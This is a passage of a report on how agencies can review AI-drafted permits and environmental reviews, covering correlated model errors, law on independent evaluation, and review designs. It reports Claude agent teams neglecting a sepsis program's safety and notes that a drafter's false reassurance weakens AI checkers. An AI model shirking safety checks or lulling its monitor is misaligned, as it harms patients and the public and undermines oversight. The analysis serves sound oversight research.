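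Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and changing the tool or the programming language did not remove them.

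Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. A second or third opinion is therefore still useful when errors are correlated, though less useful than it would be if they were independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reached a gloomier result for models as judges. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever the majority of 100 human readers had chosen. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth, using a standard formula from survey statistics:

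effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, two judges would be worth 1.4 votes and an unlimited number only 2.6.

The majority vote of a panel of nine AI judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar tests, the best judge beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the items on which they all agreed. In each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors, the two models came from different developers. One of these pairs was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors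 slightly more similar.

Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. This may exaggerate the problem, because some of the panel's "errors" may be defensible readings that the models share. But even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only about 2.7 independent votes. On a different task, where the models chose the better of two answers and the panel was right 93% of the time, they were worth 2.0. By the same measure, ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

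These two experiments differ partly because Ron and colleagues compare the vote with an average program, whereas Kohli compares it with the best judge. An agency can identify the best judge only if it already has an answer key.

In Kohli's panel, the judges vote, so a judge that alone spots an error is outvoted by the other eight. In permit review, an agency can instead send a claim to the reviewer of record whenever any checker objects. An extra checker can then only increase the number of errors found, but it also adds false alarms, which take up the reviewer's limited time. The useful measure under this rule is how many errors at least one checker finds.

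### Two reviews of the same document

Song measured this with whole reviews instead of single verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents in Korean (ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. In 900 review sessions, Claude checked the documents under several arrangements, and so did three outside models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

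One fresh-session review by Claude plus one review by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the errors (56.7%), a third more than the 64 (42.7%) that two fresh-session reviews by Claude found.

GPT-5.4 may have helped because it differs from Claude or because it is a better reviewer. Alone, it found 64 errors, compared with 56 for Claude's fresh-session review. Song also compared the mixed pair of Claude and GPT-5.4 with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 documents where no session had failed, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. That difference was not statistically significant, so most of the gain could have come from a stronger reviewer.

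The experiment can't show whether the benefit of a second model comes from its being different or from its being more capable, because Claude wrote every document and each outside model differed from Claude in ability as well as origin. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different but weaker model, gave reviews no better than Claude's own. The comparison would be clearer if GPT-5.4 had written half of the documents. Claude would then be a more useful second reviewer of those documents than GPT-5.4 if the benefit came from difference, but GPT-5.4 would still be more useful if it came from ability.

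In Song's counts, Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed 65. Two independent reviewers with the same abilities would both have missed about 54, which implies a correlation of about 0.31 between the models' misses. That correlation accounts for only about 11 of the 65 shared misses. Replacing one model with an equally skilled reviewer whose errors were completely independent would still leave about 54, because each reviewer would miss more than half of the errors.

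Several details make the 56.7% figure uncertain. Three rounds of Claude's fresh-session reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main result uses the round that found 56. Across all the rounds, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of fresh-session reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. A program matched findings to planted errors, partly by comparing keywords with a Korean answer key. In the round behind the main result, 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found and may have made the mixed pair look better than it was.

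About 70% of each reviewer's findings matched no planted error. Some may have been real defects that nobody planted, but a person would have to read them all to find out.

Starting a fresh session did not by itself significantly improve Claude's reviews, which scored 28.6% on F1, compared with 27.1% in the session that had produced the document. This doesn't contradict the experiments on models' blindness to their own errors, because Claude inserted these errors deliberately, as instructed. Still, the result means an agency shouldn't expect a new session to help much with errors that are hard to see.

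Results also depended on the kind of document. On tutorials, each of the six arrangements with an outside model scored higher than any of the four with Claude alone. On code, Claude's review in a fresh session scored highest. A permit is more like a tutorial than like code, which is a modest reason to prefer an outside checker, but the tutorial result is based on only ten tutorials.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found that two models can differ greatly in the kinds of error they catch. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large reviewed 55 machine-learning papers containing 145 planted errors. Given only the text, Pixtral-Large found 36% of the numbers that contradicted another part of the same paper, while Qwen2.5-VL found 1%. Neither model found any of the reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls when the tables show it rising.

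The choice between those two models would matter a great deal to an agency worried about wrong numbers, and an overall score would not have shown why. On average, the two models caught only 12% of the errors. Adding a one-sentence instruction to check the paper's claims against its results raised that to 22%. Both models are old and were writing general reviews of long papers. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, newer models that received one sentence and the passage it cited did far better.

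### When each agent leaves the checking to another

The formula treats p1 and p2 as fixed, but a model may become less careful when it is part of a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All nine ran on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between them. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by one agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and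 5 points or less with two other models.

The teams ran the finished program on real data less often, noticed less often that it was missing sick patients, and tried less often to fix the problem when they did notice. In a statistical analysis, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap. Each programmer tended to finish its own part and treat the safety of the whole program as outside its task. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency.

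Adding reviewers did not reliably solve the problem. The researchers tried having programmers review each other's parts, and also tried giving the review to separate agents or to the manager. They also told the reviewers to look specifically for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any part of it.

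This is indirect evidence about permits, because the task forced a trade-off between safety and cost, whereas a wrong leak limit is an error. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gap was between 3 and 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained it less well. The study covers only Claude models, and a Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour.

Still, it is a reason to be careful about what a drafter's instructions say. If a prompt mentions that a checker will verify every number, the drafter may verify fewer itself. Suppose the drafter then accepts 15% of false claims instead of 10%, while the checker still accepts 5% and the correlation between their errors stays at 0.3. Out of every 1,000 false claims, 31 would get past both, up from 25. The checker can also become less strict, as Lijo's AI reviewers did when their instructions exaggerated the drafter's accuracy.

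Dividing a permit among several agents can also let contradictions through review. If two agents use different leak limits in different sections, each section can pass its own review, and the contradiction will remain unless an agent or person is assigned to read the sections together.

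## What do the law and professional rules require of a reviewer?

American environmental law has a rule for officials who sign documents written by an interested party, though it was designed for human drafters. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) lets a company seeking a permit prepare the environmental review of its own project under the agency's supervision. Under a provision Congress added in 2023, the agency then "shall independently evaluate the environmental document and shall take responsibility for the contents".

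An official must both evaluate a sponsor's document and take responsibility for it. Signing the document unread fulfills only the second duty.

### Fifty years of outside drafters

The duty of independent evaluation goes back to lawsuits of the early 1970s. In *Greene County Planning Board v. Federal Power Commission* (1972), the commission had relied on an impact statement from a state power authority that wanted to build a transmission line. The federal appeals court in New York ruled that the commission had to write its own, because an applicant's statement might well rest on "self-serving assumptions". A year later, in *Life of the Land v. Brinegar*, an engineering firm with a financial stake in a new runway at Honolulu's airport had helped write the impact statement. Another appeals court still accepted the statement, because government officials had taken a substantial part in the work.

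As a compromise, federal regulations of 1978 let a contractor write a full impact statement, but the agency had to choose the contractor, and the contractor had to declare that it had no financial interest in the outcome. An applicant could write only the shorter environmental assessment. The government dropped that restriction in 2020, and the 2023 amendment wrote the change into the statute. In 2025 the White House council that had issued the regulations withdrew them all and left each agency to set its own procedures, as the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) explains.

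The law once controlled both who could write the document and how the agency checked it. It now relies mostly on the agency's check, but the statute doesn't define "independently evaluate".

Two decisions by the federal appeals court in Denver suggest what the phrase requires. In 1998 the court said that enough agency oversight can make up for a contractor's conflict of interest. In 2002, in *Utahns for Better Transportation v. U.S. Department of Transportation*, it found the impact statement for a Utah highway inadequate, partly because federal agencies had ruled out an alternative route as too expensive based on the applicant's unverified cost estimate. The Utah case is probably the closest precedent for a wrong leak limit in an AI-drafted permit, because an important figure came from the applicant's side and nobody at the agency checked it.

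Judges in these cases looked at what officials did, such as commenting on drafts and checking important figures. They didn't ask how many errors that kind of review would catch. An agency with a long record of comments and revisions could therefore pass the test even if its reviewers missed most of the mistakes.

Suppose a sponsor drafts its impact statement with a commercial model and the agency checks it with the same model. The old cases treat independence mainly as freedom from the applicant's interests, and the agency's checker has no stake in the project. But if the model misreads 40 as 60 both times, the agency has repeated the sponsor's reading instead of evaluating it. No court appears to have decided whether such a check counts as independent.

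### Who has to prove what

In a licensing case, the applicant normally has the burden of proof. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions and courts review them, puts the burden in formal hearings on whoever proposes an order. The NRC's long-standing hearing rules put it on the applicant. An opponent of a reactor licence must first raise a specific dispute and offer some support for it, and the applicant must then prove its case on that point. The applicant usually has to show that its claim is more likely true than not.

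A reviewer of record can therefore object to a leak limit of 60 without knowing the right one. She can ask the company where the 60 comes from, and if it has no good answer, she doesn't have to approve it. The law puts the burden of proof on the applicant, so she doesn't have to disprove a draft's claims, even if its polish makes her feel that she must.

The company has to justify the 60 only until she signs the permit. After that, a neighbour who thinks the 60 is wrong has to prove it in court, where challengers must show that the agency made an error and judges presume that officials did their work properly. If the agency refuses the permit, the company becomes the challenger and has to show that the refusal was unlawful.

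A new law may make refusals harder to defend than approvals. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) describes it as the biggest overhaul of federal project approvals in decades. *The Managers’ Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (Bookbinder, 2026) analyses the version before the Senate in November, so details of the signed act may differ. Under the Clean Water Act, states certify that projects meet their water quality standards. The amended bill required a state that refuses certification, but not one that grants it, to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that no reasonable condition would have made the project acceptable.

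Bookbinder, who opposes the law, acknowledges that states have used refusals to stop fossil fuel projects. Whoever is right about the law, the rule gives a state official who finds a doubtful figure in an AI-drafted application a reason to let it pass. The shift in the burden of proof is therefore legal as well as psychological.

### What a court would examine

The APA's main test is whether a decision was arbitrary or capricious. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required agencies to examine the relevant data and connect the facts rationally to their choices. A decision can fail this test if the agency overlooked an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

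Courts apply this test to the administrative record, which contains the material the agency had before it when it decided. They judge the reasons the agency gave at the time, and the agency's lawyers can't supply better ones afterwards.

Judges rarely ask how carefully an official read the file. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he studied the record and how much he relied on his staff. Courts today usually allow such questions only when a challenger has strong evidence of bad faith. If an official accepted an AI's draft after a brief glance, the court would normally see only the signed document and the evidence behind it.

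Agencies also tend to leave drafts and internal discussions out of the record. It is unsettled whether they can leave out a model's prompts, the passages it retrieved and the checker's report. If an agency cites a clean checker report as a reason to trust the permit, it will have trouble keeping that report from the court.

A challenger's chances depend on the type of error. If the permit sets a leak limit of 60 but the design document in the record has 40, the agency's explanation contradicts its own evidence, and she has a strong case if the mistake affected the outcome. If the permit lacks a second leak test, she has to persuade the court that the test was an important issue, and courts often refuse to consider objections that nobody raised with the agency first. If she argues that inspections every 24 months are too infrequent, she will probably lose, because the court will treat the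 interval as the agency's expert judgement even if a model chose it and the reviewer just kept it.

### Does deference protect weak review?

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a Supreme Court decision of May 2025, makes such challenges harder. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. Its impact statement of more than 3,600 pages did not fully analyse the effects of the extra drilling and refining that the railway might cause elsewhere, and a lower court threw out the approval for that reason. The Supreme Court reversed. Five of the eight justices who took part said courts should accept an agency's choices about the scope and detail of a review if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". They added that a gap in the statement doesn't necessarily invalidate the approval.

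In *The Price of Speed*, Xuereb (2026) argues that weakening NEPA in this way moves the costs of development onto the public instead of reducing them. The article is not about AI, but its argument extends easily to AI drafting. A drafter decides which effects to discuss at length and which to mention briefly. If a court accepts those choices because they belong to the agency, it will also accept them when a model made them and no official reconsidered them. Deference assumes that an expert exercised judgement, and the *Morgan* rule makes it hard to find out whether one did.

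AI may also make agency documents easier to attack. In *Using AI in NEPA Review*, Saren (2025) argues that AI-assisted statements will be especially vulnerable if agencies can't trace the reasoning behind them or show real public participation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Litigating the Future* (2025) predicts that AI will help private parties more than agencies in drafting, public comments and litigation. A reviewer of record may have time to check only a fraction of a draft's claims, while an opponent has months and, with a good model, could check all of them against their sources.

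Both arguments can be right, because they concern different errors. AI helps opponents find wrong figures, invented references and contradictions between sections, and an agency can't defend those as expert judgement. *Seven County* protects choices about what to study and how much detail is enough, and a reviewer is also more prone to anchoring on the draft when judging those choices. An agency worried about lawsuits would therefore have good reason to check the draft's numbers but less reason to question its structure.

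Saren also expects closer scrutiny because the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in 2024, so courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. That change matters if a model misreads a law, but it does little for a neighbour who disputes a leak limit. Saren proposes going further by having courts test an AI's technical output much as trial judges screen expert witnesses, when they may ask for a method's known error rate. Few agencies could provide that rate today. The proposal would give them a reason to measure it, but it fits poorly with *Seven County*.

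Reviewing bodies still catch some weak reviews. Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada* reports that an Interior Department appeals board halted the approval of the first data centre on federal land. Officials had relied on an environmental review for a solar plant, and the board found that opponents would probably win their claim that this violated NEPA. As far as the report indicates, the case did not involve AI drafting. But a drafting tool that retrieves passages from past reviews could similarly reuse the wrong project's analysis, and the mistake could be harder to notice.

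### What the new permitting law changes

No court appears to have ruled in 2026 on whether an AI-drafted permit or impact statement is lawful. BAAJA may affect such documents more than any ruling so far has, mainly by changing what happens after someone finds an error.

Under the older law, a court that found a serious flaw in an environmental review ordinarily canceled the approval, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the November version of BAAJA, a court could only send a flawed NEPA review back to the agency, and the permit would stay in force in the meantime. Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, adds that the original bill cut the time to file a NEPA challenge from six years to 150 days and sent these cases directly to the appeals courts. Bookbinder thinks 150 days is enough for people who followed the review, and objects mainly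 to the weak remedy. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, argues that NEPA will be almost impossible to enforce without meaningful remedies.

The agency itself may also find it harder to correct a permit. The November version barred agencies from revoking or materially changing a permit except in limited circumstances. One exception covered urgent and substantial harm to health or the environment, but Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group that opposed the bill, notes that the amendment also required the harm to be "immediate". Another exception was so vague that the group could not predict how courts would read it. If the agency discovers after two years that the leak limit should have been 40 instead of 60, it may have to keep the limit at 60 unless an exception applies.

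Supporters see these limits as a benefit. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) argues that environmental reviews are burdensome and vulnerable to litigation, and that political abuse of permitting threatens every kind of infrastructure. A developer can't finance a power line if a later administration can cancel its permit. But if a permit is hard to correct after it is signed, reviewers have to catch more of its errors beforehand.

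The agency may have an incentive to check less. In Lijo's model of checking time, a reviewer checks less when missed errors have milder consequences for her. A court order to do more analysis while the project continues is a milder consequence for an agency than losing the permit. Deadlines add to the pressure to check less. Earthjustice reads the November version as giving agencies one year to decide many applications that need no detailed environmental review.

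The act also sets deadlines for permitting software. *BAAJA implementation* (Johansson, 2026) describes separate dates for defining common data standards, assessing agencies' readiness and putting the required tools into service. Common standards could help a checker compare a leak limit with its source, because both would carry the same label and unit. They would also let an error spread quickly if several agencies copied the wrong value from a shared record.

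### Rules for the human check

The main federal rule on AI oversight is a memorandum the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if a human is involved in the decision. Agencies must test such systems before using them, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal.

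Whether an AI use is labelled high-impact depends largely on what counts as a principal basis for a decision. *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (National Law Review, 2026) reviews the Environmental Protection Agency's inventory of 82 AI uses. Only one working system was labelled high-impact, a tool that helps choose which hazardous waste producers to inspect. One regional office was testing generative AI to summarise public comments and draft replies. The agency did not label that use high-impact because it did not regard the output as the principal basis for a decision.

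That classification is defensible, since an official still decides, but the same reasoning could exempt almost any drafting tool whose output a person signs. The AI can also affect the decision without being its principal basis. For example, if the summary leaves out a comment about the leak limit, the official may never consider the objection.

Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University quoted in the National Law Review, calls a human in the loop "an impoverished way to think about what agencies owe the public". Dooling doesn't oppose AI in government, but suggests that agencies bring algorithms into human processes instead of adding humans to automated ones.

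The European Union's AI Act is more specific about the reviewer. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Those people must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

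The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments delay the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The listed uses include deciding who receives public benefits and helping judges research facts and law. Ordinary building and environmental permits are not on the list, and the act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work. A court's drafting tool is therefore more likely to fall under Article 14 than a permit agency's.

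Awareness is a weak safeguard, because Skitka's warnings to students did not help them notice what the aid had missed. Article 14 has a stronger rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The act doesn't require a second person for other high-risk systems.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, with little or no human involvement, when those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but people usually still have a right to contest the result and to have a person intervene.

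Since a December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, a signature is not always enough to avoid Article 22. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

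*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes a recommendation from a decision. Under the SCHUFA judgment, however, a recommendation can count as a decision when the person who receives it nearly always follows it. An insurer whose doctors sign almost every AI-drafted refusal might face the argument that the drafts are themselves decisions. A company that receives a bad permit decision could not use this argument, because the judgment applies the GDPR, which protects only individuals.

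The test is also awkward to apply when the AI drafts well. If an AI is right 98% of the time, a careful reviewer and a careless one will both follow it in nearly every case. To tell them apart, a court would need to know what the reviewer did when the AI was wrong. California's laws on coverage refusals and police reports avoid this problem by requiring human review or a signature however often the reviewer agrees with the AI, but a signature doesn't show what the reviewer checked either.

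### The self-review threat in auditing

Accountants have a stricter rule for people who check their own work. An auditor gives investors an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair. The international ethics code for accountants defines a self-review threat as the risk that accountants will not properly evaluate their own or their firm's earlier work. This threat arises when the auditor's firm also prepared part of the accounts. For listed companies and other clients of public importance, an audit firm may not take on extra work that might create this threat in the audit. For other clients, the firm can sometimes reduce the threat by giving the two jobs to different staff.

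The United States tightened its rules for auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing the company and about $27 million from providing it with other services. In 2002, Congress barred auditors of public companies from keeping those companies' books, designing their financial systems, and selling them several other services.

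An AI model earns no fee and faces no lawsuit over its earlier work, which would be reassuring if the problem were one of money, as the Enron case makes it seem. In a fresh session, the model also has no record of having written the draft.

But the ethics code lists self-interest as a separate threat, so self-review is a concern even when no money is involved. An accountant who misunderstood a lease when entering it in the accounts may well misunderstand it again when auditing them, and a model can repeat its own mistakes in the same way. Using one model to draft and review may be even worse than using two accountants from one firm, because two sessions of the model have identical weights, while the accountants have similar training and manuals but different minds.

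A vendor that sells both the drafter and the checker also has a financial motive for leniency, because it looks better if the checker finds few faults in the drafter's work. It has less reason than an independent competitor to make the checker strict. Before relying on the checker, an agency could reasonably ask how well it catches planted errors, just as an investor would want more than a company's own word about its profits.

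A complete ban on AI self-review would still be hard to justify on error rates alone. An audit client can usually find another competent firm, but an agency that copied the auditors' ban might have to replace an accurate checker from the drafter's own model family with a less accurate one.

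## How can review be organised so that it still finds errors?

An audit firm can avoid reviewing its own work by turning down a client, but a permit agency usually has to use its existing staff and tools. It can still decide what the reviewer sees first, what the checker gets to read and which parts of a file someone reads closely. It can also measure how many errors its review misses, though few agencies do this now.

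### Deciding before reading the draft

The reviewer can write down her own answers to the main questions before she opens the draft. For the sealed building, she would record the leak limit from the engineers' design document, the tests she expects the permit to require and how often someone should inspect the building. When she reads a limit of 60 in the draft, she can compare it with the 40 she wrote down. Her notes protect her from anchoring on the draft, and her list of expected tests gives her a chance of noticing that the second leak test is missing.

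Doctors already used checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt hasty judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the same idea on AI advice. They showed 199 online workers photos of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it.

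| | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient, AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion after a choice, wait or click | 57% | 27% |

The delays undid a little under half of the harm from wrong suggestions. They did not improve accuracy overall, which implies that people also followed slightly fewer of the right ones. The three kinds of delay did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing first works better than waiting 30 seconds. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from wrong suggestions, so an agency should expect similar complaints from its staff.

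Later experiments gave mixed results. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had people judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. A wrong AI assessment reduced their accuracy most when they saw it before making their own judgement. Public-sector systems usually show the assessment first and ask the official to confirm or change it. In Catalonia, officials using one such system to predict whether prisoners will reoffend disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

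Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two well-known brain teasers. Those who could try each puzzle before consulting ChatGPT scored 67%, compared with 49% for those who had its help from the start and 33% for those without ChatGPT. Those who could try first also asked it about twice as many questions. These results suggest that a first attempt makes people readier to use good advice. But ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so the experiment didn't test whether people would reject bad advice.

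*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 70 doctors, found no overall benefit from having doctors make their own diagnosis before consulting the AI. Doctors scored 75% unaided, 82% when they made their own diagnosis first and 85% when they consulted the AI first, and the difference between the last two scores was not significant. The doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so staying close to its answer usually helped.

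Deciding before seeing the AI's answer doesn't guarantee that reviewers stay independent afterwards, either. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who made their own diagnosis first converged strongly on the AI's once they saw it. Physicians who used the AI throughout agreed with it less and were no less accurate. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three measures of this kind failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent.

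Deciding first is most likely to help where the reviewer can find the right answer and the AI may have missed it. That is true of the leak limit, which she can check in the design document, but it may not be true of a calculation that a specialist would need a week to repeat. It makes sense to ask her for about five answers rather than a rival draft, and to have the software save them before it opens the permit, because otherwise a busy reviewer will fill them in afterwards. In Everett's trial, deciding first added 57 to 92 seconds to a case that took ten or eleven minutes. A permit would need longer, perhaps half an hour.

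### Linking every claim to its source

A reviewer checks more claims if each check is quicker. *From Data to Evidence* (Mandelli, Wang and O'Reara) describes an "evidence contract" for reactor documents, a small record that software attaches to each chunk of source text. It contains the document's name, the page, the section title, the time the software read the file and a content hash, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters the text. The record stays with the chunk throughout drafting, so a reviewer can go from a sentence in the draft to the paragraph or table row it is based on.

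Suppose these links cut the time to check a claim from three minutes to one. In 40 minutes, the reviewer could check 40 of the draft's 60 claims instead of 13. If only one claim were wrong, her chance of finding it would rise from 22% to 67%. In Lijo's model of checking time, easier checking also reduces the errors left in the final documents, while improving the drafter does not at first reduce them. If the average time to find an error falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the share of drafts with a remaining error drops from 0.85% to 0.42%.

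Mandelli and colleagues tested their system by drafting the safety report for Idaho State University's small teaching reactor. It produced 53 sections in about 90 minutes from roughly 140 documents, and inserted 201 markers where the documents lacked something the regulator requires. A human author might have worded the report so that those gaps didn't show. The first draft also contained four critical factual errors. One section described the fuel as highly enriched uranium, although this reactor uses low-enriched fuel, because the search had returned general guidance written for other reactors. A link to the source would not necessarily have exposed that mistake, because the reviewer would still have had to notice that the linked page was about other reactors.

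The system also compares each sentence with the retrieved source passages and flags it if its meaning is too far from all of them. That should catch an invented topic, but it would probably miss a sentence that gives a limit of 60 where the source gives 40, because the two passages are otherwise so similar. Ordinary software should therefore compare the digits as well. Another check looks for numbers that differ between sections. It found three conflicts, including two values for the reactor's power, one from a source that predated an amendment. This check doesn't convert units, so it would also report 500 psi and 3.45 megapascals as a conflict, although they are the same pressure.

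The evidence contract records where the text came from but not which model used it. An agency should also save the model's version and settings, the prompt, and the chunks the model received. Then, if someone discovers two years later that a draft confused two buildings in a table, the agency can find the other permits that the same version drafted from similar tables. Storage is cheap, but a court may read the records, which some agencies will see as a drawback.

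### What to give the checker and what to withhold

A checker needs the original documents and the legal criteria, not just the drafter's extracts. It should not see the drafter's explanation of why the draft is right.

Telling an AI reviewer to ignore something is evidently not enough, so the software has to leave it out. Everett and colleagues found this by accident when they instructed their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, which was in the same message. The AI's "independent" list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases where it could see the doctor's answer, compared with 3% where it hadn't seen it.

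False reassurance can do more harm to a review than a false alarm. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to look for security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from an analysis program, some of which were false. Notes that falsely said a safety check was present lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the supposed fault. A drafter's comment that it has "verified the limit against the design document" is the same kind of reassurance, and the checker is likely to accept it without checking.

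Instructions in the prompt did not reliably make the models more sceptical. Liu and Gao had more success when they tested each assurance in a separate session and then showed the model the ones that failed. That raised accuracy by 12 points for one model, though the gain for a second model was about half as large and not significant.

Finding missing content needs a different approach. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that in legal drafting a reviewer can find such an omission only by redoing the work.

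A checker can redo part of the drafting work. In one session, it reads the application and the law without the draft and lists what the permit should contain. In another, it checks the draft for each item on the list. Such lists helped checkers of medical notes, but only partly. The checker should work from the building's plans as well as the general criteria, so that its list can include the second leak test. The reviewer can also add items from notes she wrote before seeing the draft.

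Mandelli and colleagues also list what a document should not contain. Their reactor has no emergency core cooling, but general guidance discusses it at length, so a model may describe a system that doesn't exist. The software blocks this once someone marks the system as not applicable. In the pilot, the team had not yet marked six such sections, and the model made unsupported claims in all six.

Models from rival companies share many errors, so the checker should be whichever model is most accurate on the agency's own documents. Running it costs little, but people have to spend time on its false alarms.

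### Reading where the AI did not point

If the checker's flags decide which sections the reviewer reads closely, she will tend to miss whatever the checker misses. The simplest remedy is for her to also read some randomly chosen sections that the checker didn't flag.

Suppose the permit has 20 sections and the checker flags four. Two of the other 16 contain errors. If the reviewer also reads three of the 16 at random, she has a 35% chance of reading at least one of the two bad sections. That is weak protection for this permit, but over 50 similar permits she would read 150 unflagged sections, about 19 of them bad. If she recognised even half of those, the agency would know that its checker was passing bad sections. Software should select the sections, because a reviewer left to choose will favour those she finds easy or interesting. It can pick sections on safety limits more often than the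 rest. The support for this measure comes from sampling theory, and no trial appears to have tested it on AI-drafted permits.

Random reading still starts from the draft, so it can miss a topic that the draft leaves out. For a small share of files, say one in 20, a second official should work from the application, without seeing the draft or the checker's report, and write down what the permit should require. Williams describes this kind of redoing, which takes as much work as review did before AI.

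When the second official's findings differ from the permit, a third person should settle each difference without knowing which version was produced with AI, because the official who worked without it may be the one who is wrong. The comparison also gives the agency an error rate and a time for the same work done without AI, which most studies of AI drafting lack.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

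Airports have long measured how well people find rare problems. Screeners look at X-ray images of thousands of bags and almost never see a bomb, and people detect fewer targets when targets are rare. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and gives the screener feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the inserted threats. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

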